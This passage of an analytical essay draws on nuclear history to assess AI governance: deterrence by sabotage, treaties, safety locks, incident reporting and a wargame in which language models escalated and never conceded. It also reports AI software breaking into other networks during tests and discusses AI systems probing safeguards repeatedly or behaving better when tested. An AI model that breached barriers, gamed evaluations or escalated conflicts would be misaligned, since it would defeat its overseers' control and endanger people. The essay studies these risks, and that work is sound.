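Optimists overstate how much people controlled. One-point safety did prevent nuclear explosions at Palomares and Thule, but no naval procedure placed the signalling officer who blocked Captain Savitsky's way on the ladder of the submarine B-59. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with a yearly risk of 1%.

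Even if humanity survived the nuclear age entirely through deliberate control, that is only one success. Laplace's rule of succession would then give the next attempt to control a dangerous technology a two-in-three chance of success. Few people would board an aircraft with those odds, and much of the estimate comes from the rule's starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely.

Governments have not ended the nuclear danger either. Thousands of warheads remain, and no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. The most ambitious early plan was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Governments have made progress largely by correcting mistakes. They set up the hotline after the Cuban crisis, tightened export controls after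 India's 1974 test, and set numerical limits on accidental explosions after two bombers had scattered plutonium. One-point safety is an important exception, because engineers built it in before the crashes that tested it. On the whole, though, the record gives much more support to repeated correction than to a plan that has to work the first time.

The pessimists' conclusion does not follow either. A student who passes an exam by guessing has not shown that studying is useless. Similarly, if humanity survived the nuclear age by luck, optimists cannot cite its survival as a precedent, but the other reasons for or against a particular plan still hold. The documented failures of control are separate evidence. Sagan's finding that American units played down their own close calls counts against any plan that relies on organisations to report their mistakes voluntarily, though it counts less against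 a plan designed with that weakness in mind.

The pessimists' conclusion is also too broad. If nuclear luck is a reason to distrust every plan, it is also a reason to distrust a worldwide ban on building more capable AI, because a ban is a plan that would need inspectors, penalties and governments that kept their word for decades.

### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the bomb, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. In response to the common objection that the two technologies are too different to compare, Hatz argues that many of these works don't depend on close similarity. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry over AI, look for policies that failed, or cite the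 radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have taken such ideas seriously before.

A warning from nuclear history often applies to AI more easily than a success does, because copying a success requires everything that made it work to be present again. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. Soviet spies learned its secrets despite very strict security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind and little time would remain. This warning applies as long as ideas leak from AI companies roughly as they leaked from Los Alamos.

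Hatz's review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the 43 it covers cannot show how often scholars studied nuclear history and found nothing they could use. Comparing AI with nuclear history can improve a plan without being evidence that the plan will work. Hatz notes that researchers themselves warn about drawing conclusions from one case when there is no way to see how history would otherwise have gone.

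### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted the logic of mutual destruction to AI, calling their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by attacking its data centres. This vulnerability gives each state a reason not to try.

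Waltz thought nuclear threats worked even when they were doubtful, because the loss was so much greater than anything an attacker could gain. Sabotage is a much milder punishment. Let G be the value of winning the race, L the cost of a wrecked project, and p the chance that sabotage succeeds. Since successful sabotage also takes away the prize, a state is deterred when

(1 − p) × G < p × L

If the loss is 1,000 times the prize, as in the earlier nuclear example, any p above about 0.1% is enough. If the loss is a wrecked project worth only a fifth of the prize, p must be above 83%. These values are invented, but leaders who expect AI to give the winner lasting dominance will set G very high. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes policymakers who treat falling behind in AI as a total loss, although China has long deterred the United States with far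 fewer warheads.

MAIM therefore needs sabotage that almost always works. In Waltz's terms, that is closer to defence than to deterrence, so his most persuasive argument for nuclear deterrence does not apply to MAIM.

MAIM also creates a timing problem, because a government has to act before its rival finishes, whereas second-strike forces let it wait. A government that believes a rival is weeks from success has a reason to attack on poor evidence, much as it would under launch on warning. It also has to keep the sabotage from starting a larger war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, neither of which had nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union considered striking China's first nuclear facilities but did not. These cases suggest that governments find preventive attacks easiest against weaker states, but MAIM is meant to restrain equals.

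Hatz also describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that uses deterrence in the opposite way. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. A credible threat of retaliation would make the threat of sabotage less credible. Someone who believes deterrence alone kept the nuclear peace could accept either proposal, or neither.

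### Agreements before a disaster

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and point out that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. If a norm against misuse only forms after a disaster, AI governance would have to wait for one. Röhrlich thinks that account of the 1940s is too simple. Several people who shaped the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and it took more than a decade after the war to create the IAEA. That makes the lack of a comparable AI disaster less important, but the slow pace is discouraging for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

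Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use, whereas an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Röhrlich answers that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where those lines lay, and that people had to negotiate them. It helped that inspectors could measure how far a country had enriched its uranium. Many researchers hope the advanced chips used to train AI could serve a similar purpose, since few companies make them.

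In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) sets out when an international system like the nuclear one might suit AI. The AI would have to pose a serious risk of broad harm, take substantial resources to acquire and use, and depend on physical assets that can be monitored. The most advanced models may meet these conditions for a while. But AI is becoming cheaper, and Klyman and Piliero note that people can freely download many models only one generation behind the best. Controls on chips can't undo a model's release once it is public. An agreement on chips might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it, and its value would depend on what people did with the extra time.

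Equal treatment also matters. In work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Rival countries would probably reject an AI agreement that froze one country's lead, as the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan.

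In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Like the terms of nuclear agreements that worked, incident reporting and safety checks are steps that a government knows how to carry out and that others can verify.

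The captains who obeyed the Incidents at Sea Agreement already knew how to keep their ships apart, but governments that signed a promise to keep control of AI would be promising something that no engineer can yet guarantee. The day before Burnham spoke, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told him in a letter that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal (2026), *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

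Klyman and Piliero apply the naval agreement more directly, proposing that countries warn one another about dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs, as the two navies did about dangerous manoeuvres. This is one of the more promising ideas to borrow, because the naval agreement probably changed how crews behaved, and it limited conduct without requiring anyone to give up a technology.

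Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined national legislation the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that this wait is long enough. A Sandia engineer took seven months to trace the loose nut that armed four bombs in 1962, and investigators of the false alarm of November 1979 gave up after four months without reproducing the fault. Engineers with AI tools may work faster, but they would be examining a system far more complicated than a bomb's wiring.

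A national law also covers only some developers. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. If any one developer could cause a catastrophe and each independently has a 95% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all avoid it is about 77% with five developers and 36% with twenty. Preventing nuclear war also depended on every nuclear state, but there were only ever a handful, and each was a government that others could threaten or bargain with.

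### Locks on systems that can act

Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for a "permissive action link for AI". Klyman and Piliero quote him describing it as "a safety technology that you would want your competitors to use". Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared these locks with the Soviet Union. A similar safeguard for AI would need less trust than a treaty, because each side would want it for its own protection.

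Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it failed to. In Hatz's summary of his 2024 article, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. Sharing a complex safeguard requires engineers from both countries to work closely, which risks exposing each side's secrets. An AI safeguard might be a simple procedure that any company could copy from a published paper, but if the safeguard depended on how a company trained its best model, sharing it could give away what rivals most want to know.

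The safeguard would also have to hold against the system it restrains, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, can act to get around it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. This does not prove that the software had hostile aims, and Biddle is sceptical of people who think it did. For a safety engineer, the motive matters less than the fact that software pursuing an assigned task got through barriers meant to keep it out.

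A low failure rate offers less protection against a program that can keep trying. A barrier that fails one time in a million is good protection against a crash or a fire, which tests it once. But a program that can make a million different attempts, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance, has about a 63% chance of getting through. A capable program could do better by learning from its failed attempts. Sandia's engineers worried that one fire might defeat two supposedly independent links, and engineers restraining an AI system also have to worry that it will search for such a common weakness and find it.

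Klyman and Piliero note that anyone able to retrain a model on dangerous data can cheaply remove its safeguards. The nuclear locks worked partly because the armed forces also used guards and fences and had few weapons to watch. The weapon safety programme is therefore a good precedent for funding technical protection and testing it under the worst conditions, but not for expecting a lock alone to be enough.

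### Whether automation removes hesitation

Several nuclear close calls ended safely because someone hesitated. Arkhipov calmed his captain, Petrov doubted his computer, and Perroots advised against raising the American alert level. If such hesitation was part of the luck, automation could remove it.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each side chose its move without seeing the other's. Before acting, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention, which they did not have to honour. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

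| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of an all-out strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

AI Frontiers repeats a widespread claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger" 95% of the time. In Payne's results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, which are very different from firing. The figures for tactical use may also count models that never used a tactical weapon. Each level seems to include everything above it, so a model that went straight to threatening an all-out strike would count as having passed the level for tactical use.

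The most worrying result about hesitation is that the models never chose a concession, even when they were losing. They had eight to choose from, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. Kennedy helped end the Cuban crisis by agreeing to give up American missiles in Turkey. GPT-5.2 also became far more aggressive when the scenario had a deadline. It passed the level for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

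The experiment has several weaknesses. No people played the same game, though Payne cites earlier work in which language models were more aggressive than security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Every game had a winner, which may have made concessions look like defeat. Payne also added random accidents that replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one. An online critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could never make a move less aggressive. This is a serious problem for the last column, because accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, but it does less to explain why nobody conceded. Newer models have since replaced the three that Payne tested, and they may behave differently.

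Governments also have a motive to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne describes their earlier experiments, which suggest that an automated threat may be more believable because humans have less control over it. Schelling's rocking boat relies on the same loss of control.

AI Frontiers considers it very unlikely that any government will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. American law calls for keeping a human involved, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should not have that authority, and leaders rarely want to give up their most important power. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions. This is reassuring about what governments intend today, but a government that feared losing its leaders in an attack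 might reconsider. That fear led Eisenhower to give commanders advance authority to fire and the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

The more immediate danger is that people will still decide whether to use nuclear weapons but will lose the time or the evidence that would make them hesitate. AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring missiles guided with the help of AI could leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) write that an AI system could contribute to a nuclear war without launching anything or even recommending a strike, by affecting the information that reaches leaders.

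*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports a survey experiment on how the available options affect support for a nuclear strike. When respondents saw only one nuclear option, 31.6% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 27.6% supported one that would kill two million. When they later saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but 40% supported one strike or the other. The casualty estimates stayed the same, so accurate information did not prevent the shift. The experiment surveyed the public rather than presidents and did not involve AI, but it suggests that an AI system that drafts a list of options could influence a decision even if every fact on the list is right.

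An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how false information can get past people. During the war with Iran, an American analyst asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed troops were preparing to board the ship when officials looked again at the intelligence and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) gives the details in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

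One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. Both claims skip several steps, since American forces would first have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and the fighting would have had to grow. The incident is better evidence about how well people check the information they are given. Petrov became suspicious partly because an attack with five missiles made no sense. The intelligence report looked like any other, so its readers had less reason to doubt it. Keating (2026) uses the case in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* to argue that keeping a human involved is not enough. People were involved at every stage, and they stopped the operation only when it was well under way.

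### Learning from near misses in time

The public learned about the Chinese ship months later, and only because four people spoke to CNN. If the nuclear safeguards that worked came mainly from correcting mistakes, laws that make companies report AI incidents may be the closest match to them. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and from January 2027 a New York law will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws cover companies, so they probably would not have revealed the military's mistake.

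How much anyone learns from reports of AI failures will depend on the reporting rules. The Pentagon did not count the four wrongly armed bombs of 1962 as an accident, and NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm counts in the 1980s. Hatz describes a proposal by Ortega that developers decide in advance which events they must report, which would make it harder to explain away an embarrassing one. Regulators would also need a record of the failures that developers caught early, because without it they could not tell whether a frightening report came from a sturdy system or a fragile one.

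Reporting helps only if the early failures are visible and people survive them. Most nuclear accidents met both conditions. When a bomber crashed, everybody nearby knew, and the bomb's conventional explosive could scatter plutonium without destroying a city. The known AI failures have been survivable too, but a more capable system could fail in a way that nobody notices or nobody can undo. A bomb behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected, but an AI system that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. If so, a long run of good test results would be weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a warhead.

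The other difference is how fast the technology changes. In 1990, 29 years after the Goldsboro crash, only about half of American nuclear weapons had modern electrical safety, but the weapons changed slowly enough for a late correction to be useful. If engineers need a year to understand an AI failure and a company releases a stronger system every six months, two new systems will be in use by the time they understand it, and what they learned may not apply to those systems.

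### What a plan would have to show

Without the nuclear precedent, a plan for AI needs its own evidence. Hatz reports that Wasil and colleagues want developers to follow "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear power regulation. Under this principle, a developer must show that certain risks are below a set limit before going ahead, so regulators don't have to prove that the system is dangerous. If the AI Security Institute is right that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep much more capable systems safe, no developer can currently meet that standard for such systems.

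A plan for a designed exit should say what would have to be true for the danger to be over, and how outsiders could tell. It should name particular abilities, the limits on them and the people who check, because "humans keep control" is not specific enough. The plan should also say which results would lead the planners to stop. Otherwise they can treat every near miss as proof that the safeguards worked, as American officers often did.

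Testers need about 300 independent trials without a failure, under conditions like those of actual use, to show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 100 attempts. Even that would be weak assurance against a failure that could kill millions. Testing alone won't be enough to show a much lower failure rate, so developers would also need to understand why the system behaves as it does, as Sandia's engineers did with their weak links.

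A plan should also work with ordinary people in charge. The Cuban crisis might have gone worse with a different president, or with Arkhipov on another submarine. Planners could test this by giving many different operators realistic false alarms without warning and counting how many catch the error. They should then ask what happens if the least careful developer in any country ignores the plan, and how people would recover from the first serious failure. A plan that depends on every developer following the rules and on no failure happening needs a degree of success that nuclear governments never achieved.

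A plan that fails these tests may still be worth adopting. Kennedy chose a blockade, although nobody could show that it would work, because he thought an air strike would be worse. A government may likewise adopt an unproven AI plan because the alternatives look more dangerous. It should then publish its comparison of the options, including its estimate of the chance that the plan fails, so that the people who would bear the risk can dispute it.
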